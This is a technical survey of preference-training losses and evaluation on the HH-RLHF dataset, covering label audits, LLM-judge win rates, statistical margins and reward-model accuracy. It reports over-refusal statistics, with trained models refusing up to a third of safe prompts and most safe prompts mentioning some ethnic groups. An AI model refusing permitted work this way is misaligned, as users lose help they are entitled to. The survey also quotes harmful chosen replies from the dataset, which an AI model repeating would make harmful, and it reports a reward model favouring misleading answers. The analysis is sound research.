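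$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = L_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the chosen and the rejected reply, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. If $p_w$ is 0.5 and $p_l$ is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and the penalty before weighting is 0.51. The penalty shrinks as the chosen reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. In the run that *ORPO* plots, the rejected replies became less likely while the chosen ones stayed about as likely as under plain SFT. ORPO needs no reference model, so it makes half as many forward passes per batch as DPO. It still imitates the chosen replies, so their quality matters as much as before.

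### How much the reference model passes on

The exact solution from which DPO starts shows how strongly the reference model, which here is the SFT model, should influence the final one. For two replies $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is a hundred times as likely to write an evasive non-answer $b$ as a clear refusal $a$. With β at 0.1, the two become equally likely after training if the refusal's reward is 0.46 higher, which corresponds to 61% of people preferring it. With β at 0.5, the reward must be 2.3 higher, which corresponds to 91% preferring it.

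At the usual β of 0.1, an ideal DPO model could thus overcome a poor reference quite easily. But a real one has to learn from the pairs in the dataset, and it can learn that clear refusals are better only if the pairs contain enough of them. Imitation and preference training use the same chosen replies, so any kind of reply missing from that set is missing from both steps.

The overlap also leaves DPO less room to improve the model. *KTO* notes that a reference model is hard to improve upon after SFT, so the implicit reward of good replies may stay flat even when training goes well. Most of the change then comes from making bad replies less likely. But skipping SFT hurt DPO in the same paper's tests on Llama models. DPO without SFT did significantly worse than KTO without SFT, which matched SFT followed by DPO.

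### The chosen harmless replies

Chehbouni and colleagues examined what kinds of reply the crowdworkers had chosen in the harmless part of the dataset. They drew up three categories from 400 conversations, then labelled 4,200 randomly selected conversations, a tenth of the harmless training data. They accepted the crowdworkers' judgments about which requests were harmful and looked only at how the assistant dealt with them.

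| Label | What the chosen reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Declines for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Avoids harm only by failing, for example with nonsense, a repeated question or a misunderstanding | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Goes along with the request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

In an acceptable example, a user calls old people a burden on society, and the assistant says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it. In an unhelpful one, a user asks for a list of perverse words, and the reply has a placeholder where a word should be. In a harmful one, a user wants to pay an immigrant worker off the books, and the assistant recommends buying a slave on the dark web.

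With 4,200 labels, the sampling error in these shares is at most about 1.5 percentage points. Disagreement over the categories matters more. A single auditor labelled each conversation, and nobody checked the label. When the auditors labelled 400 conversations a second time, the totals were almost the same, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.50. With these proportions, the two labels matched about 70% of the time. In one conversation, the assistant wished that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator found harmful and another acceptable. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than the label on any single conversation, although people from outside the team might have drawn the boundaries between categories differently.

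The categories also fit some conversations badly. Crowdworkers were supposed to provoke harmful replies, but one asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup and another asked whether time flows only forward, neither of which calls for a refusal.

If the shares hold for the whole harmless part, its 42,537 training pairs include about 18,600 harmful chosen replies, 18,900 unhelpful ones and 5,000 acceptable ones. A model that imitates every chosen reply in HH-RLHF would then learn from harmful replies in almost 12% of its examples and from proper refusals or safety advice in about 3%. The chosen replies in the harmless part have less weight in training than their number suggests, because they are short and contain about 14% of all chosen tokens.

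Selecting only the acceptable replies for imitation would be difficult. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a small classifier on their labels to sort the rest of the harmless part. In their check, it was 81% accurate on harmful replies and 79% on unhelpful ones, but only 52% on acceptable ones.

### Refusals after training

The auditors then trained their three old models with SFT and DPO. They trained one version of each model on the helpful part alone, another on all of HH-RLHF, and a third on a filtered copy that left out every prompt containing one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They tested the models on XSTest, a set of questions that includes some that are dangerous and others that only sound dangerous. Each model answered every question 25 times.

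| Base model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | All of HH-RLHF | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 49.2% | 23.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpful part | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | All of HH-RLHF | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Filtered | 39.3% | 17.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | Helpful part | 1.0% | 0.1% |
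| OPT-2.7B | All of HH-RLHF | 62.5% | 26.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | Filtered | 59.3% | 21.4% |

The models trained on the helpful part almost never refused, and none of the models had much earlier safety training, so the refusals must come from the harmless part. The models learned to some extent to distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. Their refusal rates were higher on unsafe prompts by 27 percentage points for GPT-2 large, 28 for Pythia and 37 for OPT. GPT-2 large refused much more often than Pythia, but it was no better at choosing when to refuse.

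Chehbouni and colleagues measured refusal rates crudely, by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "i am a computer program". This method counts an apology for not understanding the question as a refusal, and the trained models did produce such apologies. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 large's replies after training on all of HH-RLHF, and in 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Confused apologies are also common among the chosen harmless replies, so in some of the 61% the model was probably imitating a failing assistant rather than recognizing danger. The search would also miss refusals in unusual words. The auditors cut every reply off at 50 tokens.

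The models refused safe prompts about some groups of people more often than others. The auditors inserted each identity term into each of the 50 XSTest questions about discrimination. GPT-2 large refused 92% of the safe questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". Terms such as "young" and "old" are more frequent in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more frequent in the harmless part, so the models may have learned to treat certain words as a sign of danger.

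Filtering out those words lowered GPT-2 large's refusals of safe prompts by about ten points and OPT's by almost five, but did not lower Pythia's. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three models. The filter also changed the size and make-up of the training data, so the identity terms may not account for the whole effect. Every model in the table went through both SFT and DPO, so the results do not show how many refusals came from imitation and how many from preference training.

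### Li's comparison across sizes

Experiments with small models are useful for comparing training methods only if the method that does better on a small model also does better on a large one. Li tested whether this holds, though not on HH-RLHF. The study used OXRL, a program that runs 51 training methods with the same code for everything but the loss. Its roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours.

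The base models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all already trained for chat. The task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The preference pairs contained the models' own attempts at its 7,473 training problems, while SFT used the correct solutions. The score was the share of 1,319 test problems on which the model's final answer was correct.

In the first experiment, Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, while IPO scored 52.4% and KTO 50.5%. The study's version of β-DPO scored 45.8%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%.

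With 19 comparisons, one or two could easily look significant by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons and here requires a p-value below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 was below the usual threshold but above the corrected one.

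This doesn't prove that the variants are equally good. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points from run to run. A variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the corrected test, so the experiment could easily miss a real improvement of three or four. Each method also ran at default settings, which for SimPO were a β of 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. At those values, the chosen reply meets the margin only if its tokens are, on average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected reply. That is practically out of reach, and SimPO might have done better with other settings.

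A software fault further weakens the comparison. The five runs of each method were meant to use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. But the seed never reached the component that orders the training data, and for 12 of the 20 variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss. The reported accuracies for those runs still differ, which is hard to explain because the test involved no randomness. Li later fixed the fault and retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at this size with three different seeds each, and their ranking did not change.

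### SimPO from last to first

The second experiment compared methods across the four model sizes. The table's results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from the repaired runs. The GRPO result is from the better of two working versions, and Li did not train GRPO on the larger models because each run needs two GPUs.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
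| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. SFT went from the best offline method at 1.5 billion to the worst at 7 billion.

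Li trained only LoRA adapters for the 7-billion-parameter models, which could have caused the reversal. To check, Li repeated three methods with LoRA on the 3-billion-parameter model. SimPO scored 6.9% with both LoRA and full training, and the scores for SFT and DPO changed by less than two points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, although Li could not run full training at the largest size.

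A solution counted only if its answer was in the required format, which is why the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7%. When Li accepted answers in other formats, it scored 62.9%. Under this looser rule, the results at 7 billion parameters were 85.0% for DPO, 83.1% for IPO, 82.5% for KTO, 81.0% for SimPO and 80.3% for SFT, so SimPO's first place under the strict rule depends on the format of its answers. Under both rules, SFT falls from first to last of these five methods, and DPO rises past IPO and KTO.

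The software fault also affected the largest models, so each figure at that size is effectively from a single run. SimPO leads DPO by two points under strict scoring, and with 1,319 problems, each score has a standard error of about one point.

The differences between methods almost disappeared outside the task the models were trained on. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19 points apart on GSM8K but only half a point apart on MATH, a set of harder problems. The gap was similarly small on three tests of general reasoning.

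Li's results can't show which method is best on HH-RLHF. Unlike the usual Pythia experiment, Li's used mathematics problems, which have right answers, preference pairs that came from the models themselves, and models that had already learned to chat. But the order of the methods changed with model size even though the code, data and loss functions stayed the same. A researcher who finds a better loss with Pythia-2.8B therefore needs at least one run on a larger model before recommending the loss for larger models.

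### Comparisons across sizes on HH-RLHF

Some evidence comes from HH-RLHF itself, on which Hong and colleagues trained three sizes of OPT with ORPO, DPO, PPO and SFT. The table gives the share of prompts on which a reward model scored ORPO's reply higher.

| Model | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against DPO on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 84.0% | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 82.7% | 49.4% | 50.5% |
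| OPT-1.3B | 78.0% | 70.9% | 57.8% |

Tests on the smallest model alone would have suggested that DPO was better than ORPO, but ORPO won easily on the largest, and even that model has less than half as many parameters as Pythia-2.8B. This change in results is far larger than the variation between the three rounds of testing, which was under one point. However, ORPO beat SFT at every size.

The judge was a reward model built on OPT-1.3B and trained on the same preference data, so its scores may differ from human judgments. Learning rates are another possible cause. *KTO* recommends different rates for different model sizes, and a rate that works well for DPO at 125 million parameters may hurt its performance at 1.3 billion.

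*KTO* has the largest comparison across model sizes, covering Pythia models from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models from 7 to 30 billion. The training data combined HH-RLHF with two other preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the SFT target replies. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference training brought virtually no improvement over SFT alone. Differences between training methods became statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above, and only Llama models in that range matched the target replies.

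The paper also tested a simplified, offline form of PPO that gave every chosen reply a reward of +1 and every rejected reply −1. This method did as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, so at the sizes most people use for HH-RLHF, the test could not distinguish DPO from a much cruder method.

These results look worse for small models than those from the usual Pythia-2.8B experiment, where *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* found DPO about five points above SFT. The tests differ in several ways. The judge in *KTO* considered harmlessness and conciseness as well as helpfulness, and people had written many of the target replies. Noise in a modest-sized test can also hide a five-point gain.

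Some rankings stay the same when the model size changes. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, β-DPO beat DPO by 4.0 points with Pythia-410M and by 5.6 points with Pythia-2.8B. Plain DPO's win rate was 25 points higher with the larger model.

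## Win rates decided by a language model

Most papers on HH-RLHF use a stronger language model, usually GPT-4, to judge which of two small models writes better replies, because human judges are slow and expensive. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) calls the GPT-4 win rate the standard metric when there is no true score for each reply.

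### The standard test

Most papers follow the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO:

1. Take a test prompt that consists of one human message.
2. Let the trained model write a reply, at a chosen sampling temperature and up to a maximum length.
3. Look up the reply that the crowdworker chose for the same prompt.
4. Call one reply A and the other B, in random order.
5. Ask GPT-4 which of the two is more helpful. It has to compare them in one sentence and then give only the letter.
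6. Repeat this for every test prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 picks the trained model's reply.

GPT-4 is not told where either reply came from and must choose one. It also writes a one-sentence comparison of the two, which researchers can check.

Rafailov and colleagues include four of these records. In one, a user wants help with an essay on the Civil Rights Movement. In the dataset's chosen reply, the assistant doubts that it can write an essay and asks what the user wants to say. The DPO model wrote a long paragraph, also offered to write the essay, and reached the length limit while still asking questions. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's reply for its detail.

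Another user asked for the home address of J.B. Pritzker, an heir to the Hyatt hotel fortune. The DPO model refused for privacy reasons, while the chosen reply gave some facts about the family but no address. GPT-4 picked the refusal, although it was told to judge only helpfulness.

In the other two examples, GPT-4 picked the dataset's chosen reply. When a user asked what brought the United States into the Second World War, the DPO model's reply included made-up alliances, while the chosen reply named Pearl Harbor. GPT-4 judged the chosen reply accurate, but that reply places the attack a month before the country officially entered the war, and Congress actually declared war the next day.

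The last user asks for 7 plus 2. The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's chosen reply is 11, and GPT-4 preferred it as the accurate answer. (The paper prints the same explanation for this verdict as for the one on the war, probably by mistake, but its caption confirms that GPT-4 got the sum wrong.)

Four hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that a judge's verdicts on helpfulness also depend on other things, and that some of the replies a model is compared against are very poor.

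### What varies between papers

Rafailov and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. Papers that name only "GPT-4" may have used a later version, and the March 2026 paper on sharpness-aware training used GPT-5-mini. Changing the judge can shift every win rate in a paper, so the gap between two methods in the same paper is more informative than either win rate alone.

The question given to the judge also varies. In the HH-RLHF test of TYPO, GPT-4 had to pick the more helpful and harmless reply. Its instructions were to consider accuracy, bias and possible harm, among other things, and to ignore length and writing style. This wording better suits a dataset that is partly about harmlessness, and it could reverse some verdicts, for instance when one reply gives dangerous advice and the other declines.

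Some papers compare a new model's replies with a rival model's instead of with the dataset's chosen replies. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* (Xue, Wang and Ji, 2023) does this for a method called MEET, which trains a model on both chosen and rejected replies, each with its own learned signal. The signal for good replies is then used whenever someone uses the model. An older method, Chain of Hindsight, uses ordinary phrases such as "A good conversation is" as the signals.

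Xue and colleagues also let GPT-4 declare ties. On 128 prompts from HH-RLHF, the stronger version of MEET beat Chain of Hindsight 63 times, lost 34 times and tied 31 times. The same verdicts give a win rate of 49% if ties count as losses, 61% if they count as half a win, and 65% if they are excluded.

Sampling temperature matters because a model that does well when it picks its most likely words may do badly when it samples more randomly. Xue and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for their main comparisons, while the paper on sharpness-aware training used 1. Rafailov and colleagues tried several temperatures and compared the methods using the best temperature for each.

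Picking the best temperature on the test prompts inflates a method's win rate. Suppose a model's true win rate is the same at five temperatures and each measurement has a standard error of three points. The highest of five independent measurements will then be about 3.5 points too high on average. The real effect is smaller because the five tests use the same prompts. Tuning rival methods the same way inflates their win rates too, but the threshold for beating the chosen replies stays at 50%, so the claim that a model beats those replies is most at risk of being wrong.

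A few papers do not make clear what they measured. In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) reran the DPO paper's experiment with its published code to check their own set-up. They tested Pythia-2.8B on 100 prompts and then on 500, and found their results in line with the original. But they define the win rate as pairwise accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the model correctly tells the preferred reply from the rejected one. Measuring this requires neither a generated reply nor a judge.

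The definition does not fit their graph, which plots the win rate against sampling temperature. Pairwise accuracy depends only on the probabilities that a model gives to two existing texts, so sampling temperature does not affect it. Either the definition is a mistake and they ran the usual test, or the graph shows something else.

The difference between a win rate and pairwise accuracy matters for the paper's main experiments, on a dataset called HelpSteer-2D, where its new method scored 45.6% on data with added noise. That could be a decent win rate against strong replies, but it would be a poor pairwise accuracy, since random guessing would get about 50%.

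### The evidence for GPT-4 as a judge

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's only on summaries of Reddit posts. Their 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a background in computer science, each judged 25 pairs of summaries. One summary in every pair came from PPO at temperature 0, PPO's best setting. The other came from DPO, the SFT model, or PPO at temperature 1, which produced the worst summaries of the three.

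GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with two different questions. The "simple" question was which summary better covered the important points. The "concise" question added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details.

| | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple question | 47% | 27% | 13% |
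| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise question | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| GPT-4 agreed with people, simple question | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agreed with people, concise question | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| People agreed with each other | 65% | – | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues conclude that it is a reasonable substitute for human judges. The win rates support this conclusion less well. People preferred DPO to PPO, but GPT-4 preferred PPO when asked the simple question and DPO when a sentence about concision was added. Even with that sentence, GPT-4 gave the SFT model a win rate 11 points lower than people did.

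GPT-4 also agreed with people slightly more often on DPO's summaries with the simple question than with the concise one, but the win rate it gave DPO was much less accurate. This is possible because errors in opposite directions cancel in the win rate. With the simple question, GPT-4 disagreed with people in 30% of judgments and the win rate was 11 points too low, so it must have rejected a DPO summary that people liked in about 20.5% of judgments and accepted one that they disliked in about 9.5%. With the concise question, the disagreements split more evenly, at 18.5% and 14.5%, so the win rate was only four points too low.

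High agreement also means less when one side usually wins. People picked PPO at temperature 1 only 17% of the time. Two people who ignored the summaries and voted at random with those odds would agree in 72% of cases, so agreement of 85% to 87% is less impressive than it looks. Papers on new losses usually compare two methods of similar quality, which is closer to the comparison between DPO and PPO, where GPT-4 matched a human judgment only about two times in three.

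People preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of the 272 judgments, but many of these were second opinions on the same pair, so the figure has a margin of error of six to seven points. DPO's lead is only just distinguishable from chance.

It is unclear how far these results apply to dialogue. A judge can check a summary against the original post, but must know the correct answer to judge a reply about history or arithmetic. Judging dialogue can also mean choosing between a refusal and a useful but risky reply, which almost never happens with summaries.

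Researchers can easily run a partial check of GPT-4's judgments by showing it the chosen and rejected replies from the HH-RLHF test set and counting how often it picks the one the crowdworker picked. But if a quarter of the crowdworkers' labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 75% of them.

### Length and order

When asked the simple question, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues added the request for concision. Their dialogue question contains no such request, which could favour DPO in particular. Xue and colleagues noticed that their DPO model tended to write long replies and did well on HH-RLHF but poorly on summaries. They attributed the difference to length, which helps on HH-RLHF but not on summarization. They based this on a reward model's scores and on reading examples.

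Longer replies can also be better, so a preference for them is not always a bias. The essay example is ambiguous because the DPO reply was both much longer and more useful than a request for more details. GPT-4 also rejected the long, false answer about the war. To separate quality from length, AlpacaEval 2 estimates how much a judge favours length and subtracts it. Telling the judge to ignore length, as in the test of TYPO, is easier, but it works only if the judge can comply.

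Judges can also favour whichever reply they read first. Suppose that GPT-4 would prefer a model's reply on its merits 60% of the time, but in a share $b$ of comparisons it simply names the first reply. With $w$ for the win rate on merit, the measured win rate is

$$w_{\text{first}} = (1-b)\,w + b \qquad\qquad w_{\text{random}} = (1-b)\,w + \frac{b}{2}$$

The formula on the left applies if the model's reply always comes first, and the one on the right applies if the order is random. When $b$ is 20%, the fixed order gives a win rate of 68% and the random order gives 58%. Randomizing the order removes the advantage of coming first, but it still pulls every win rate towards 50%, which makes real differences look smaller.

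A researcher can get a more accurate win rate by asking the judge about each pair twice, once in each order. If the verdict changes with the order, it isn't evidence of quality, and the researcher can count the pair as a tie. In this example, a fifth of the pairs would be ties, and the model would win 60% of the rest, which is the right answer. This method requires twice as many calls to the judge.

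### Why the chosen reply is a low bar

The chosen replies were a sensible standard for a small model in 2022, but some, like the wrong sum above, are plainly bad.

The harmless part of the dataset makes a high win rate even easier to reach. Chehbouni and colleagues found only about 12% of the chosen replies in this part acceptable, so a model that has learned to refuse politely should beat most of them. About 27% of the test pairs come from this part. If the single-turn prompts have the same mix and a model wins 80% of the harmless ones, it needs to win only 39% of the helpful ones to reach 50% overall. It could therefore match the chosen replies overall while giving worse answers than the 2022 assistants to ordinary questions.

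A capable modern assistant would win nearly every comparison with the chosen replies, which makes the test easier and less sensitive to differences between models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the chosen reply has a reward of 0, a model whose replies have a reward of 2 beats it 88% of the time, and a model whose replies have a reward of 3 beats it 95% of the time. Those win rates are seven points apart, but in a direct comparison the better model would win 73% of the time.

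### Golden HH and Hölder-DPO

One remedy is to replace the weak replies, as in Golden HH, a curated version of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 rewrote the low-quality ones. It has about 42,500 training and 2,310 test examples, almost exactly as many as the harmless part of the original, so it appears to leave out the helpful part.

Fujisawa and colleagues used Golden HH to test Hölder-DPO, a loss designed for data with many wrong labels. Write $p$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to the recorded choice, which is the logistic function of DPO's margin. The loss is

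$$L = -(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{\gamma}\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^{1+\gamma}\big]$$

The setting $\gamma$ is a positive number, by default 2. Differentiating by the margin shows how strongly each pair pulls on the model. In DPO the pull is $1-p$. In Hölder-DPO it is

$$\gamma(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma}(1-p)^2$$

If the model gives both responses in one pair equal odds, with $p$ at 0.5, and another pair looks mislabelled, with $p$ at 0.05, their pulls in DPO are 0.5 and 0.95. The suspicious pair therefore has nearly twice as much influence. In Hölder-DPO with $\gamma$ at 2, the pulls are 0.375 and 0.014, so the suspicious pair has less than 4% as much influence as the other. Statisticians call a method redescending if a label's influence falls to zero as the label looks increasingly wrong. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property. However,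 Hölder-DPO also ignores correct labels to which the model assigns a very low probability.

Hölder-DPO was compared with other losses on two small models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2, with up to 40% of the labels flipped and ten random seeds per experiment. GPT-4 compared the models' replies with the chosen replies in Golden HH. Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate on both models, but only Phi-2 trained with Hölder-DPO exceeded 50%, and only slightly.

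Phi-2 is about the same size as Pythia-2.8B but considerably stronger, so Golden HH is clearly the harder test. It is still surprising that a model this small can match GPT-4. If the prompts do come from the harmless part, this may be because the best answer to many of them is a polite refusal, which a small model can learn from tens of thousands of examples. A result on Golden HH would then be a poor measure of how well the model answers ordinary questions. Both of the replies GPT-4 compares are also in its own style, since the small models were trained on its text. If GPT-4 tends to rate that style higher, the result partly measures how well a model copies it.

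Fujisawa and colleagues also used the method to look for wrong labels in the original HH-RLHF. After training, they estimated from the values of $p$ that about 25% of the labels were wrong, and they flagged the pairs with the lowest values. The 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers implies the same error rate if both groups err equally often.

The estimate depends on $\gamma$, which makes the match less convincing. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% with $\gamma$ at 2 and 44% with $\gamma$ at 8. An estimate near 25% at the default setting could therefore come from data with considerably more errors. On Golden HH, though, the estimates were almost exact.

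In many of the flagged pairs, an assistant ought to refuse the prompt, but both replies supplied the information. Neither reply is the right choice in such a pair, so swapping the label would not help. Removing the flagged pairs raised the GPT-4 win rate of every method, and plain DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data.

### How large the sampling error is

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of prompts. If a model's win rate is $w$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

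$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a win rate of 60% on 256 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 256}$, or 3.1 points, and the interval runs from 54% to 66%.

Papers usually compare methods, and the difference between two win rates is less certain than either rate alone. If two models have similar win rates on separate sets of 256 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of either rate, and the 95% margin of error is about 8.5 points. A method that scores 60% is therefore not clearly better than one that scores 54%.

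Most researchers test both models on the same prompts, which helps. Some prompts are easy to win because the dataset's reply is nonsense, and both models will tend to win them. Such prompts tell us nothing about which model is better, and a paired comparison removes their noise. Let $b$ be the share of prompts on which only the first model beats the chosen reply, and $c$ the share on which only the second does. The difference in win rates is $b - c$, with a standard error of

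$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the models score 60% and 54% on the same 256 prompts and get different verdicts on 20% of them. Then $b$ is 13% and $c$ is 7%, the standard error is 2.8 points, and the margin is 5.4 points. The six-point lead is now slightly larger than the margin. If the two models' verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on about 49% of prompts, and pairing would not reduce the margin.

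The table gives the 95% margins, in percentage points, for win rates near 60%. The margins in the last column hold if the two models get different verdicts on 20% of prompts.

| Prompts | One win rate | Difference, independent | Difference, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 13.6 | 8.8 |
| 128 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 7.7 |
| 256 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| 2,700 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

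The bottom row covers roughly the whole single-turn test set. Readers can't calculate the paired margin from two win rates, because it depends on the share of prompts on which the verdicts differ. Authors would have to report that share or release the verdict for each prompt.

### Three published gaps

β-DPO beat plain DPO on Pythia-2.8B by 57.1% to 51.5%, a lead of 5.6 points. On 256 prompts, that would be within the independent margin of 8.6 points and right at the edge of the paired one. Without pairing, it would take about 615 prompts for the lead to exceed its margin. β-DPO also won at two smaller sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation than a single result would suggest.

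MEET's lead over DPO is far less secure. Xue and colleagues report a gap of 5.47 points between wins and losses for its stronger version on HH-RLHF, according to GPT-4. On 128 prompts, this is 57 wins against 50 losses. If the two methods were equally good, the gap in 107 decided comparisons would have a standard error of about ten prompts, so a lead of seven is unremarkable. (The published percentages for wins, losses and ties add up to 129 prompts, so one of them must be slightly off.)

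They also scored 5,132 prompts with a reward model, which gave the stronger version a lead of 7.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The weaker version of MEET was one prompt ahead of DPO when judged by GPT-4 and 4.4 points behind when scored by the reward model. These results are compatible, because GPT-4's margin of error was about 16 points either way. Xue and colleagues trust the reward model here because it saw more examples. But a larger sample cannot correct a bias. If the reward model scores longer replies higher, it will favor DPO's longer replies on 5,000 prompts as much as on 128.

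On Golden HH, Phi-2's win rate of just over 50% would have a margin of error of about two points if GPT-4 judged all 2,310 test examples, so it is safer to say that Phi-2 matched GPT-4's replies than that it beat them. Using ten seeds does little to reduce this uncertainty. It averages out differences between training runs, but all ten models are tested on the same prompts, which may happen to favor Phi-2.

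Most HH-RLHF papers train each method only once. Another run with the same settings would produce a somewhat different model, and the margins in the table don't include that variation. In Li's mathematics experiments, DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If win rates on HH-RLHF varied as much, the independent margin for two methods on 256 prompts would grow from 8.5 to about 10.6 points. Adding prompts would not reduce the variation between runs, so a researcher with a fixed budget may learn more from a second run than from another thousand verdicts.

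## Reward models and the two objectives in the dataset

Researchers also use HH-RLHF to train reward models, whose pairwise accuracy they then measure against the crowdworkers' choices in the test split.

### Accuracy on the test pairs

A well-trained reward model usually picks the preferred reply in 67% to 75% of pairs. Havrilla and colleagues reported 72% accuracy on the helpful part of the dataset. Bai and colleagues' final reward model scored 74% on pairs from the first phase of data collection, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. The average, weighted by phase size, is 71% or 72%. Accuracy fell because the assistants had improved, and two good replies are harder to tell apart. Testing only on first-phase pairs therefore tends to give a higher figure than testing on the whole test split.

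Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the last. Their accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both model size and the amount of data, so each fourfold increase in size added a similar number of points.

Disagreement between people limits how far this can go. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the ceiling for HH-RLHF and similar test sets at 60% to 70%, yet several reward models score higher. This is possible because the agreement rate between two people is not itself the ceiling. Suppose that a share $q$ of people prefer the more popular reply in a pair. Two people then agree with probability

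$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

while a model that always picks the more popular reply matches a random person with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers implies a $q$ of about 0.755, so a perfect model would score 75.5%. But the disagreement could also be concentrated. If people were unanimous on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they would again agree 63% of the time, and the best possible accuracy would be only 63%.

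The ceiling thus lies between 63% and 75.5%, and the published accuracies suggest it is near the top of that range. It could be slightly higher still, because the 63% comes from about 320 pairs that Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually hard, since their reward model scored several points lower on them than on the full test set.

The calculation assumes that everyone has a preference to predict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without a stable opinion, as people do in surveys. In two other datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Showing people the same item again in a later session is one way to find such answers. Nobody can run this test on the public HH-RLHF records, because they contain only the dialogues, with no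 worker identities or repeated judgments.

High accuracy on crowdworkers' choices does not guarantee that a reward model will rank answers well. Bai and colleagues also tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored 86%, while people averaged 75%. In each of its three most confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. One of these answers, about American presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors.

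### HH-RLHF in RewardBench

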